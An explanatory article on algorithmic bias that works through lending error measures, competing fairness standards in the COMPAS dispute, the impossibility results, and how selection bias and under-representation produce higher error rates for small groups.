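# Algorithmic bias and how selection bias feeds it

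## How a model learns from records and how its errors are counted

Algorithmic bias is systematic, repeatable error in a computer system that produces unfair outcomes. For example, a credit model is biased in this sense if a lender using it turns away reliable borrowers from one ethnic group far more often than reliable borrowers from another. Researchers have studied such errors in lending, hiring, health care, criminal justice and face recognition. Abeba Birhane's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) lists possible origins of bias at every stage, from framing the problem to using the system.

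One of those origins is selection bias, a distortion that arises when people's chance of entering the data depends on who they are or what happens to them. Hospital records, for instance, cover only people who reached a hospital. Tracing how such a gap leads to an unfair decision requires terms for how a model learns from records and a way to count its errors for each group. Lending illustrates both.

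### From past loans to a decision

A lender wants a model that predicts which applicants will repay. The population is everyone the lender will use the model on, including future applicants. Nobody can observe all of these people, so the model learns from a training sample of recorded cases, here old loans. Each record pairs features with a label. Features are the facts available when someone applies, such as income, existing debts and missed payments. The label is the recorded outcome the model learns to predict, here whether the borrower repaid.

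Prediction depends on patterns that link features to outcomes in a particular population. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan stress that a pattern may hold in one setting and not in another. They also point out that the standard mathematics assumes predictions don't affect outcomes. In practice, they often do. For example, a college that expects a student to drop out may offer help that keeps the student enrolled.

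The obvious way to learn from the sample is a lookup table. For every combination of features, the lender works out what share of past borrowers with that combination repaid, and uses the share as a score for the next applicant who matches. The trouble is the number of combinations. Ten features with ten possible values each make ten billion, so nearly every row would be empty. A learning algorithm instead fits a formula that fills in the gaps. Least squares, one of the oldest methods, codes the label as 1 for repaid and 0 for not repaid, and picks the formula r with the smallest value of

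Σ (r(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where the sum runs over all past borrowers, xᵢ stands for borrower i's features, yᵢ for the label and r(xᵢ) for the score. If the fit is good, about 80% of borrowers with a score of 0.8 repay.

A lender turns scores into decisions by approving applicants who score above a threshold, which it sets according to what it earns on good loans and loses on bad ones. Barocas and colleagues imagine a lender for whom one bad loan costs six times what one good loan earns. If an applicant will repay with probability p, the loan makes money on average when p is greater than 6 × (1 − p), which means p above 6/7, or about 86%. A lender with higher profit margins would set a lower threshold.

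Thresholds like these govern much of the American mortgage market. Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored company that buys home loans from lenders, for years required borrowers who went through its automated system to have a credit score of at least 620. It dropped that minimum for new loan files in mid-November 2025, according to National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update*. The company still uses a threshold, but now applies it to its own risk assessment. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates* lists features of that assessment, including credit history, on-time rent payments, debt levels, cash reserves, the property and the purpose of the loan. The company expected the change to have a negligible effect on the number of approvals.

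### One set of decisions, four measures

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a loan, and 600 in each group would repay. The lender approves 500 applicants from A, of whom 450 repay, and 200 from B, of whom 180 repay. The table below also shows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, which a real lender normally never learns.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
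| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 600 | 600 |
| Would not repay | 400 | 400 |
| Approved, would repay | 450 | 180 |
| Approved, would not repay | 50 | 20 |
| Refused, would repay | 150 | 420 |
| Refused, would not repay | 350 | 380 |
| **Selection rate** | 500 / 1,000 = 50% | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
| **Precision** | 450 / 500 = 90% | 180 / 200 = 90% |
| **True positive rate** | 450 / 600 = 75% | 180 / 600 = 30% |
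| **False positive rate** | 50 / 400 = 12.5% | 20 / 400 = 5% |

The selection rate is the share of applicants whom the lender approves. Precision is the share of approved applicants who repay. The true positive rate is the approval rate among applicants who would repay, and the false positive rate is the approval rate among those who would not. "Positive" here means repayment. Many models of loan default instead treat default as the positive outcome, which swaps the meaning of the two kinds of error. Barocas and colleagues warn that this regularly confuses people.

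A manager who looks only at the loan book sees precision, the share of approved borrowers who repay, which is nine in ten for both groups. But an applicant who would repay has a three in four chance of getting the loan in group A and less than a one in three chance in group B. Of the 500 people the lender refuses in A, 30% would have repaid, compared with 52.5% of the 800 it refuses in B.

Precision misses all this for an arithmetical reason. Write p for the share of a group who would repay, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. Then

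precision = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

When p is the same in both groups, precision depends only on the ratio of TPR to FPR. That ratio is 75 to 12.5 in A and 30 to 5 in B, which is six to one in both. The lender could approve even fewer of B's reliable applicants without changing B's precision, as long as it cut approvals of unreliable ones by the same proportion.

If only 300 of B's applicants would repay, and the lender matched A's true and false positive rates exactly, the same formula shows that precision in B would fall to 72%. Barocas and colleagues prove that groups with different repayment rates cannot have both equal precision and equal error rates, as long as the lender approves some people who repay and some who do not.

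These results can occur even if the lender doesn't hold group B to a higher standard. Suppose the model gives 500 applicants in A a score of 0.90 and the other 500 a score of 0.30, while in B it gives 200 applicants 0.90 and the remaining 800 a score of 0.525. Suppose too that the scores are calibrated, meaning that 90% of people at 0.90 repay, 52.5% of people at 0.525 repay, and so on. A single threshold of 0.86 then produces exactly the decisions in the table. The features separate applicants who will repay from those who won't fairly well in A but poorly in B, so most of B's reliable applicants score 0.525 and are rejected. According to Barocas and colleagues, ordinary training often produces calibration within each group without special effort, at least where the features reveal which group a person belongs to.

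Real credit data look similar. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) analysed a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for which the US Federal Reserve had published repayment and race statistics. Among people who did not default, Black people were much less likely than white or Asian people to meet a cut-off of 620. The scores also predicted default less well for the minority groups than for the white majority. When Barocas and colleagues used the same statistics to choose the most profitable thresholds, the true positive rate for Asian borrowers was twice that for Black borrowers, even though people with the same score repaid at roughly similar rates across groups.

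In these data, "default" means falling at least 90 days behind on any account, which is far more common than defaulting on a particular new loan. The exact gaps for a real mortgage lender could therefore be quite different.

### Random and systematic error

Some of a lender's mistakes are bad luck, as when a borrower with a spotless record falls ill and stops paying. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of an error that varies unpredictably when someone repeats the measurement. Metrologists generally assume that it averages to zero. The JCGM defines systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably under repetition.

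More data reduces random error but not systematic error. Suppose 60% of a large group of borrowers repay, and a lender estimates that figure from a sample. With 100 loans the estimate will usually be within 10 percentage points of the truth, and with 10,000 loans within 1 point. Now suppose payments sent by post never reach the database, so that one in ten repaid loans counts as unpaid. As the sample grows, the estimate settles at 54%, and the lender becomes more confident in the wrong number. Anyone who knew about the fault could correct the estimate by dividing it by 0.9, but a systematic error can go unnoticed as long as nobody has an independent figure to compare the estimate with. If only group B's customers pay by post, the fault makes only that group look riskier than it is.

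The 45-percentage-point gap between the two groups' true positive rates in the loan table is too large for chance to explain. If the lender were equally likely to approve a reliable applicant from either group, chance would typically produce a gap of about 3 points with 600 reliable applicants in each group. With only 20 in each group, the typical gap would be about 16 points, which makes error rates for small groups hard to interpret.

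Measurement specialists also use the word "bias". In the JCGM vocabulary, it means the estimate of a systematic error and implies no judgement about fairness.

### What training minimises

Least squares adds up the errors for everyone in the sample and makes the total as small as possible. Most other training methods do something similar, and none of the arithmetic depends on who bears the errors. For a population made up of several groups, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) writes the average error as

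average error = Σ (group's share of the population) × (error within the group).

In the loan table, the lender gets 200 of 1,000 decisions wrong in A and 440 of 1,000 in B, counting both kinds of mistake alike. The groups are the same size, so the average error rate is 32%. If A made up 90% of applicants and each group's error rate stayed the same, the average would drop to 22.4%, and the system would look better although nobody's treatment had improved. With those shares, a change to the model that cuts A's error rate by one percentage point lowers the average even if it raises B's by eight points.

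Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) note in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* that minority groups, such as non-native speakers using a speech recogniser, contribute less to the training objective and tend to have higher error rates. A low average error gives these groups little protection, because a model with an average error of 5% can still have an error of 50% in a group that makes up a tenth of the population.

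Minimising average error gives only a weak guarantee. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* proves that, among the models under consideration, no other can match the average-minimising one in every group and beat it in some. Any model that is better for B must therefore be worse for some other group, but it may be only slightly worse there and much better for B. Okoroafor (2026) gives a medical example in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, where a guarantee about average error over all patients reveals little about the error for older patients or the patients of one clinic, for whom a different model of the same type might be far more accurate.

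The difficulty is partly that groups can need different rules. Irregular income might signal trouble among salaried workers but mean nothing among seasonal ones, so a formula that gives it a single weight has to compromise. If most people in the sample are salaried, that weight will be close to the one that best fits salaried workers. Computer scientists have designed methods that aim for low error in every group, usually by combining several rules, but these also need data from each group. Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, note that when no available rule is perfect, the guaranteed limit on the gap in error between the learned rule and the best available rule for a group shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of training examples from that group, so halving that limit takes about four times as many records.

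Training averages only over the cases in the records, so a group that makes up 10% of applicants but 2% of past loans gets a weight of 2%.

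## What makes an error algorithmic bias

A model that gives a small group little weight will often make more mistakes about its members. Those mistakes count as algorithmic bias only if they meet the definition's four conditions. There must be an error, it must be systematic rather than random, it must be repeatable, so that the same inputs would produce it again, and the outcome must be unfair. Most of the disagreement concerns unfairness, though some writers also doubt that bias requires an error.

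### Systematic discrimination and unfair outcomes

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's influential paper *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) defines a computer system as biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. Both conditions are required, so an unfair outcome that happens only by chance is not bias. Discrimination is unfair when a system denies someone an opportunity, or gives someone a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. A credit program that turns down people who repeatedly fail to pay their bills discriminates systematically, but it is not biased because its grounds are reasonable. A program that systematically turns people down because of their surnames is biased.

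Friedman and Nissenbaum sort bias by its origin. Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that predate the system. One of their examples is a program for applying the British Nationality Act 1981, under which a man counted as the father only of his legitimate children. The program applied the law correctly and so reproduced its treatment of unmarried fathers. Technical bias comes from the limits of hardware and software, such as a small screen that hides some of the options, or from turning a vague concept into a formal rule. Emergent bias appears once people use a system, often because they differ from the users its designers expected, as when people who cannot read use a system with written instructions.

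Real cases can fit more than one type. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) discusses Street Bump, a smartphone app that detected bumps as people drove and reported them to a central system for allocating road repairs. Its makers hoped it would make repairs fairer, but it did not, because smartphones were much more common in wealthy neighbourhoods. The bias looks preexisting because unequal phone ownership came before the app, technical because the app needed certain phones, and emergent because the designers misjudged who would use it. It is also selection bias, since a bump's chance of entering the data depended on who drove over it.

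Friedman and Nissenbaum, unlike measurement specialists, always treat bias as a moral fault. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, cover both uses by defining algorithmic bias as systematic deviation from a norm or standard, which may be statistical, moral, legal or social. Their running example is a university model that predicts which students will succeed. The model is statistically biased if its predictions differ systematically from the observed data, and morally biased if they depend illegitimately on, say, a student's gender.

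A model can have statistical bias without algorithmic bias, or the reverse. Suppose 30% of women and 15% of men drop out of an engineering school because lecturers treat the women badly. A model that predicts exactly those rates has no statistical bias, but a school that used it to turn women away would be punishing them for its own lecturers' conduct. Now suppose another model overstates every student's risk of dropping out by five percentage points, and the school uses it only to offer free tutoring. That model is statistically biased, but using it this way probably wrongs nobody.

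### Four cases that strain the definition

A hiring program that rejects 40% of suitable candidates in every group is not biased on Friedman and Nissenbaum's account, because it favours nobody over anybody else. It may still wrong people. A candidate can object that the program treated her worse than it should have, however others fared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls this a non-comparative complaint. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) suspects that many commercial hiring tools are open to it. Some score candidates on recorded video interviews, or on games such as waiting to pop a virtual balloon, and Narayanan knows of no good evidence that these tools predict job performance. Narayanan argues that even without any racial or gender disparity, they demean candidates by making their prospects depend on performing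 for a machine.

Programs that fail everyone equally are probably rare, though, and whether a program appears to do so depends on which groups people think to compare. When journalists tested a video tool called Retorio, the same recording scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool like that could have equal error rates for every racial group and still favour people who own bookshelves.

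Whether errors are systematic depends on their pattern across a group, since a single refused loan may look like bad luck. If a lender tosses a coin for every applicant, it will refuse about half the reliable applicants in each group, but a second round of tosses would refuse different people. The lender makes many errors, but none of them are systematic. Suppose instead that the lender has a good model for group A, which approves 90% of A's reliable applicants, and tosses a coin for group B because it has too few records to score them. Nobody can predict which of B's reliable applicants it will refuse, but it will refuse about half of them every time, compared with a tenth of A's, so the gap between the groups is systematic even though each error in B is random.

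A model can also learn a coincidence in its training data. In a hypothetical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the data happen to include several borrowers named Jamila who defaulted. A model might learn that the name predicts default, and it would then penalise every later Jamila in the same way. If every employer bought a hiring program with an equally arbitrary flaw, it could shut the same person out of every job. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision does not in itself wrong the person it affects, but that shutting someone out of a whole field of opportunities may. Penalising a name is a systematic and repeatable error. Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition covers individuals as well as groups, so the error counts as bias if a name is an unreasonable ground for rejection. An auditor who compared error rates by race or sex could miss it.

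The last case may involve no error. A bank predicts repayment from income and savings. The average Black American has less of both than the average white American, partly because of past discrimination. Even if the bank's predictions are accurate, it will refuse a larger share of Black applicants. Hellman argues that acting on such a prediction compounds the earlier injustice, which gives the bank a moral reason not to do so, although other reasons may outweigh it. Another philosopher, Benjamin Eva, holds that average risk scores should mirror real differences between groups, since it seems unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this intuition is universal. Airports scan everyone's bags even though passengers pose different risks, and people tend to see that as fair.

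Anyone who thinks bias requires error must say that this bank is at most unfair, not biased. Friedman and Nissenbaum don't have to say so, because their definition doesn't mention error. Fazelpour and Danks can say that the predictions match the facts but still depart from a moral standard. Whether the bank is called biased matters less than which remedy is chosen. If the measurements are already right, better measurement cannot help the bank's applicants, but using the predictions differently might. Fazelpour and Danks note that a model predicting low grades could harm minority students if a university uses it for admissions, and benefit them if the university uses it to decide who gets extra support.

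### Whether an algorithm itself can be biased

In June 2020, a program that sharpens blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that machine-learning systems are biased when their data are biased, and that the same program trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. He and Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's AI ethics team, then had a heated public argument. According to Stinson, LeCun's view is popular among AI researchers, many of whom think people are confused when they call mathematics biased.

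Much of the disagreement over whether algorithms can be biased comes from different definitions of "algorithm". If the word means pure mathematics, calling an algorithm biased sounds like calling addition biased. But hardly anyone denies that a whole system can be biased, such as a police force's face recognition software together with its photographs and the officers who use it. Stinson uses a definition between these two, common in computer science, in which an algorithm is a set of rules for a particular task.

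Alphabetical order shows why the task matters. It is a harmless way to divide students among equally good exam halls. In 2020, however, school boards in the Toronto area used it to assign pupils to online classes before hiring enough teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. The data contained no errors to correct, and the bias came from using alphabetical order for this task.

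A defender of LeCun's position could blame how the school boards used the rule, but that defence is less convincing for rules that favour majorities by design. The k-means algorithm divides points into k clusters, each with a centre, to minimise the total squared distance between the points and their centres. Suppose a county uses it to place two clinics along a road, with 450 people living at kilometre 0, 450 at kilometre 10, and 20 in a village at kilometre 30. The best solution by this measure puts one clinic at kilometre 0 and the other just short of kilometre 11. Everyone in the towns then lives within a kilometre of a clinic, while the villagers live about 19 kilometres from the nearest one.

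A clinic in the village and another halfway between the towns would leave nobody more than 5 kilometres away. The algorithm rejects that plan because its total squared distance is almost three times that of the plan it selects. It would place a clinic in the village only if at least 65 people lived there. The records are complete and correct, so counting each villager four times, which would also put a clinic in the village, would change the objective rather than correct the data. Stinson cites work in which researchers removed a similar unfairness from k-means by changing what it minimises.

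In 2020, Britain cancelled its A-level exams, which decide university places, because of the pandemic. Officials instead used an algorithm to adjust teachers' grades to fit each school's past results. If no pupil at a school had ever earned an A*, the top grade, no pupil there could receive one, however good they were. The adjustment tended to disadvantage state schools in poor neighbourhoods and benefit private schools. The data included every school's record, so Stinson attributes the bias to the model, which tied individual grades too closely to that record.

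Fazelpour and Danks also reject the idea that algorithms are neutral tools that people can use well or badly, because developers have to choose what a model optimises, and that choice ranks some results above others. They add that debates about algorithmic bias are nearly always about the trained model, not the procedure that learned it from data. If so, LeCun's remark explains how a model becomes biased and gives no reason to deny that it is. The remaining disagreement is about remedies. More representative data would probably have helped the photograph program but would do nothing for the villagers.

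Stinson distinguishes where a bias is located from who is responsible for it, because a fault in a dataset may result from malice, carelessness or a risk that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

### Three standards for an unfair outcome

Researchers have proposed many statistical tests of fairness. The philosopher Brian Hedden has surveyed eleven. Three of them use the measures from the loan table:

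- **Equal selection rates:** the system picks the same share of each group.
- **Equal precision:** among the people the system picks, the same share in each group have the outcome.
- **Equal opportunity:** among the people who have the outcome, the system picks the same share in each group. In other words, the true positive rates are equal.

The lender in the loan table meets the standard of equal precision but fails the other two. Hardt and colleagues, who introduced equal opportunity, also proposed equalized odds, a stricter standard that requires equal false positive rates as well.

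Equal selection rates are the easiest standard to check, because doing so doesn't require knowing what happened to the people the system rejected. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers the standard well suited to hiring and university admissions, where law or policy may call for proportional numbers, but hard to justify for predicting crime. When groups differ in the outcome, even perfectly accurate decisions violate it. If 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay a loan, a lender who predicted perfectly would approve 60% of group A and 30% of group B. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) notes that equalized odds avoids this problem, since a perfect predictor's error rates are zero for every group.

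Equal precision appeals to decision-makers because "approved" or "high risk" then means the same thing for every group. Equal opportunity appeals to applicants who would repay a loan and want the same chance of getting one as anyone else who would repay. Both sound reasonable, but a dispute over a criminal justice tool showed that they can conflict.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial risk assessment, made by Northpointe, that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to offend again. It does not use race as an input. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters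 matched the scores to criminal records for the following two years and counted any score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

A "positive" here is a new arrest, so defendants would rather not be picked by the system. A false positive is a defendant who received a higher-risk score but had no new arrest. The figures below come from ProPublica's counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
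| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (p) | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk score (selection rate) | 59% | 35% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |

ProPublica emphasized the tool's errors. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a higher-risk score. Among those with a new arrest, 48% of white people had a low score, compared with 28% of Black people. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups, as the precision figures show. ProPublica answered that this was the view of the tool's customers, mainly judges, and that defendants wrongly classed as future criminals would see it very differently.

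Both sides of the COMPAS dispute had their arithmetic right. Fazelpour and Danks suggest that defenders who call COMPAS unbiased usually mean statistically unbiased, while opponents usually mean it is morally biased, and that both can be correct.

Chouldechova found that a large gap in error rates remained at a higher cut-off than ProPublica's, which some critics had thought too low. The defendants' records did not fully explain the gap either. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, number of prior offences and severity of the charge.

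### Why the standards conflict

Chouldechova also showed that no adjustment to the tool could have satisfied both sides, given the different arrest rates. The reason lies in the formula for precision from the loan example. With p as the share of a group who have the outcome, solving that formula for the false positive rate gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR.

Suppose precision and the true positive rate are both 60% in two groups. If the base rate p is 50% in the first group, its false positive rate is 1 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6, or 40%. If p is 40% in the second, p/(1 − p) falls from 1 to two thirds, and the false positive rate falls to about 27%. The rates differ even though nobody has set a harsher standard for the first group. As long as p differs between the groups and the system makes some false positives, precision, the true positive rate or the false positive rate must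 differ too.

In Broward County, the odds of a new arrest, p/(1 − p), were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. With equal precision and equal true positive rates for both groups, the false positive rate would have been 63% higher for Black defendants. It was 91% higher, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were arrested again. The difference in arrest rates made some gap unavoidable for a tool with equal precision and equal true positive rates, but it did not determine the size of the actual gap.

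A designer who wants equal false positive rates has to give up something else. Chouldechova calculated that if precision also had to be the same for Black and white defendants, the tool would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to a new arrest, up from 28%. Alternatively, the designer can use different cut-offs for the two groups and let precision differ, which Chouldechova thinks may be preferable in some cases. If Black defendants had had the same true and false positive rates as white defendants, precision would have been about 70% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so a judge would have had reason to read the same label differently depending on the defendant's race.

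Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, without any cut-off. They start with scores that are calibrated in each group, which means that a group's average score must equal p. Write a for the average score of people without the outcome and b for the average score of people with it. Then p × b + (1 − p) × a = p, which rearranges to

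(1 − p) × a = p × (1 − b).

They define fairness in errors as a and b being the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when a is 0 and b is 1, which is perfect prediction. Even approximate fairness requires nearly equal values of p or nearly perfect prediction. The proof also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer.

When p is the same in both groups, a system can meet all these standards at once, though it won't necessarily do so. The two groups of applicants in the loan table are equally likely to repay, so the conflict between the standards cannot excuse the lender.

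### Which measure matters depends on the use

One reply to the conflict between standards is that people rarely need all of them at once. If a higher-risk score means jail, a false positive is a serious harm. Chouldechova considers a simple rule that gives everyone above the cut-off the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. Under this rule, among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is the gap in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences. With the COMPAS rates and a choice between no jail and twelve months, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who did not.

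If the same scores decided who received drug treatment or job training, a false positive would be a person who got help without needing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several scholars conclude the same gap in error rates could be unfair to Black defendants in the original use but not in this one. Robert Long adds that the same kind of error can harm some groups more than others. Unnecessarily high bail, for instance, may burden people more if they are already disadvantaged. Long would account for such differences by setting different thresholds.

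Others think one standard has priority everywhere. Hedden argues that calibration within groups is the only statistical measure fairness requires, because without it the same score would be stronger evidence about one group than about another. Lily Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups. A score calibrated for Black and white people may be miscalibrated for young and old people, so it may not "mean the same thing" for everybody. Hellman thinks a different balance between false positives and false negatives in two groups is a sign of possible unfairness but does not prove it, since the balance also depends on p.

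Critics also argue more broadly that the mathematics has little bearing on justice. Ben Green and Hu warn that treating incompatible statistics as proof that fairness is impossible is "mistaking the map for the territory". Narayanan sees the measures as at best diagnostics that can alert people to a discriminatory institution, and thinks designers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy. Even if error rates were equal, people could still object that jailing someone for crimes they might commit is wrong in itself, or that defendants cannot effectively challenge a score they don't understand. These objections are a good reason to look beyond the measures but a weaker reason to ignore them, because a defendant who wants to show that a court's errors fall mainly on one group has to count those errors.

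### When the outcome itself is mismeasured

All these calculations take p from records, and the records may be wrong. COMPAS is meant to predict new offences, but ProPublica and Chouldechova could observe only what reached the police and the courts. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people who reoffend therefore appear in the data as non-reoffenders. If police catch offenders in some groups more often than in others, the comparison between groups may be misleading.

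Suppose, for example, that half the people in each of two groups reoffend, and that a tool has the same true positive rate (60%), false positive rate (40%) and precision (60%) for both groups. Police catch 90% of reoffenders in the first group and 70% in the second, whatever their scores. An auditor who relies on arrests will conclude that 45% of the first group and 35% of the second reoffended. Precision will appear to be 54% in the first group and 42% in the second, so the tool will seem harsher on the second group. The apparent false positive rates will be about 42% and 45%, both above the true 40%, because some of the people counted as false positives did reoffend but were not caught. The same kind of error could also make an unequal tool look equal.

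The way an auditor assembles the data can distort p too. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports a mistake in the dataset behind the table above. When ProPublica had less than two years of records for a defendant, it dropped those without a new arrest but kept those with one. The sample therefore contained too many people with new arrests. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2% and also lowers precision. The true and false positive rates hardly change, because each is calculated only among people with a new arrest or only among people without one, and the mistake mainly altered the sizes of these two groups.

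## Samples that leave people out

ProPublica's mistake with the COMPAS records is an example of selection bias because a new arrest affected a person's chance of staying in the data. Correcting such an error requires knowing how people got into the sample.

### What selection does to the data

Write S = 1 for a person who enters the data, x for the person's features and y for the outcome. Let p(x, y) be the share of the population with a given combination of features and outcome. The share of the sample with that combination is then

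p(x, y | S = 1) = p(x, y) × P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1).

*Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) defines a biased sample using two probabilities. P(S = 1 | x, y) is the chance that someone with the values x and y enters the data, and P(S = 1) is the average chance across the population. People whose chance is twice the average make up twice as large a share of the sample as they do of the population. If everyone has the same chance, the ratio P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1) equals 1 and the sample differs from the population only by luck.

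*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) gives the example of a survey conducted in a town's main square, which mostly reaches people who live in the centre. Suppose 4,000 residents live in the centre and 6,000 outside it, and the interviewer meets 10% of the first group and 2% of the second. The sample then has 520 people, and 400 of them (77%) live in the centre, compared with 40% of the population. If 80% of residents in the centre and 30% of those outside it want to ban cars from the square, the town is evenly split, but 68% of the sample favours the ban.

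Here selection depends only on where people live, which is a recorded feature. Within each area the interviewer meets a fair cross-section, so the survey captures the link between address and opinion correctly, and only the mix of addresses is wrong. In symbols, P(S = 1 | x, y) = P(S = 1 | x), and p(y | x) is the same in the sample as in the population. Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift, "covariate" being another word for feature. Statisticians call it "missing at random", a confusing name because the pattern is not random. *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025) treats the two assumptions as equivalent.

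Now suppose the town posts a questionnaire to everyone, and 10% of the ban's supporters return it but only 5% of its opponents. Selection now depends on the outcome. Two thirds of the replies favour the ban, and support looks too high in both areas, at 89% in the centre and 46% outside it. Accounting for where people live therefore no longer recovers the true level of support.

Selection that depends on something unrecorded can cause the same problem. *Fast Causal Inference with Non-Random Missingness by Test-Wise Deletion* (2017) describes a hypothetical medical investigator who wants to understand a disease in all patients but has data only on low-income patients in Chicago who chose to join a study. If patients who volunteer also take their medicine more reliably, and the study doesn't record this, its recovery rates will be higher than those of patients in general with the same age, income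 and symptoms. An unrecorded influence on selection doesn't cause this bias if it is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded features.

A biased sample can still give accurate estimates of some quantities. When selection depends on the outcome alone, people with a given outcome have the same mix of features in the sample as in the population. This is roughly why ProPublica's mistake barely changed the true and false positive rates. Selection on features alone preserves the chance of the outcome for people with given features, but it can distort a group's measured true and false positive rates.

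### Why a group with few records gets more errors

If selection depends only on recorded features, the sample still contains the right relationship between features and outcomes. A model with unlimited data and a completely flexible formula would learn that relationship for every group, however small the group's share, but real models have limited data and less flexible formulas.

The first problem is a shortage of data on the smaller group. Suppose a lender has 10,000 past loans, 2% of them to group B, and sorts each group's loans into 20 equally common combinations of income and debt. Each combination contains 490 loans from group A and 10 from group B. If the true repayment rate in one combination is 60%, the lender's estimate will typically be off by about 2 percentage points for A and 15 for B. A few chance defaults among the old loans can then push reliable borrowers in B below the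 approval threshold, where they stay for as long as the lender uses the model.

A group can also suffer because the model fits one rule to everybody. Suppose a hospital uses past records to choose a single standard dose of a drug. Patients in group A need 10 mg on average and patients in group B need 20 mg. Least squares gives the sample average, which is 10.5 mg if B makes up 5% of the records. If B makes up 20% of the hospital's patients, a representative sample would raise the dose to 12 mg, which is still 8 mg too low for the average patient in B. An equal number of records from each group would give 15 mg, which is 5 mg too high for the average patient in A and 5 mg too low for the average patient in B. More records from B would solve the lender's problem, but the hospital needs a more flexible rule, perhaps one that uses a feature such as kidney function to explain why patients in B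 need more.

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto, Peterson and colleagues trained models to detect diseases in chest X-rays and varied the proportions of men and women in the training data. They used two public X-ray collections and three types of neural network. Performance fell consistently for whichever sex was under-represented. Even when that sex made up a quarter of the training images, the models diagnosed it significantly less well on average than models trained on equal numbers. Because the researchers controlled who was in the training data, their result is better evidence that the make-up of the sample affects performance than a comparison of finished products would be.

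Over-representation can also hurt a group. *Look and You Will Find It*, by Weerts, Theunissen and Willemsen, contrasts people whom fraud investigators check too often with women, who were left out of many clinical trials, so doctors knew less about how treatments affect them. If a bank flags one group's transactions more often, it will find more fraud in that group even when all groups commit fraud at the same rate. The Dutch tax authority used Dutch citizenship as a factor in its risk model for childcare benefits, so officials examined applicants of other nationalities more closely and wrongly accused many of them of fraud.

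### How the same gap hides the errors

Developers often test a model on data from the same source as the training sample, so a group that is scarce in one is scarce in the other. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 5% of people in group A and 25% of people in group B. If B makes up 5% of the test data, the overall error rate is

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%.

If B makes up 20% of the population, the model's error rate in use will be

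0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 25% = 9%.

The test understates the error by a third. Reporting the groups separately would reveal the problem, but only roughly. A test with 1,000 cases would include only 50 people from B, and chance alone could easily put B's measured error rate between about 13% and 37%.

Face analysis had this problem in the 2010s. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one widely used set of test photographs and 86.2% of another. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced set, with photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and used it to test commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The highest error rate for any product was 0.8% on lighter-skinned men and 34.7% on darker-skinned women.

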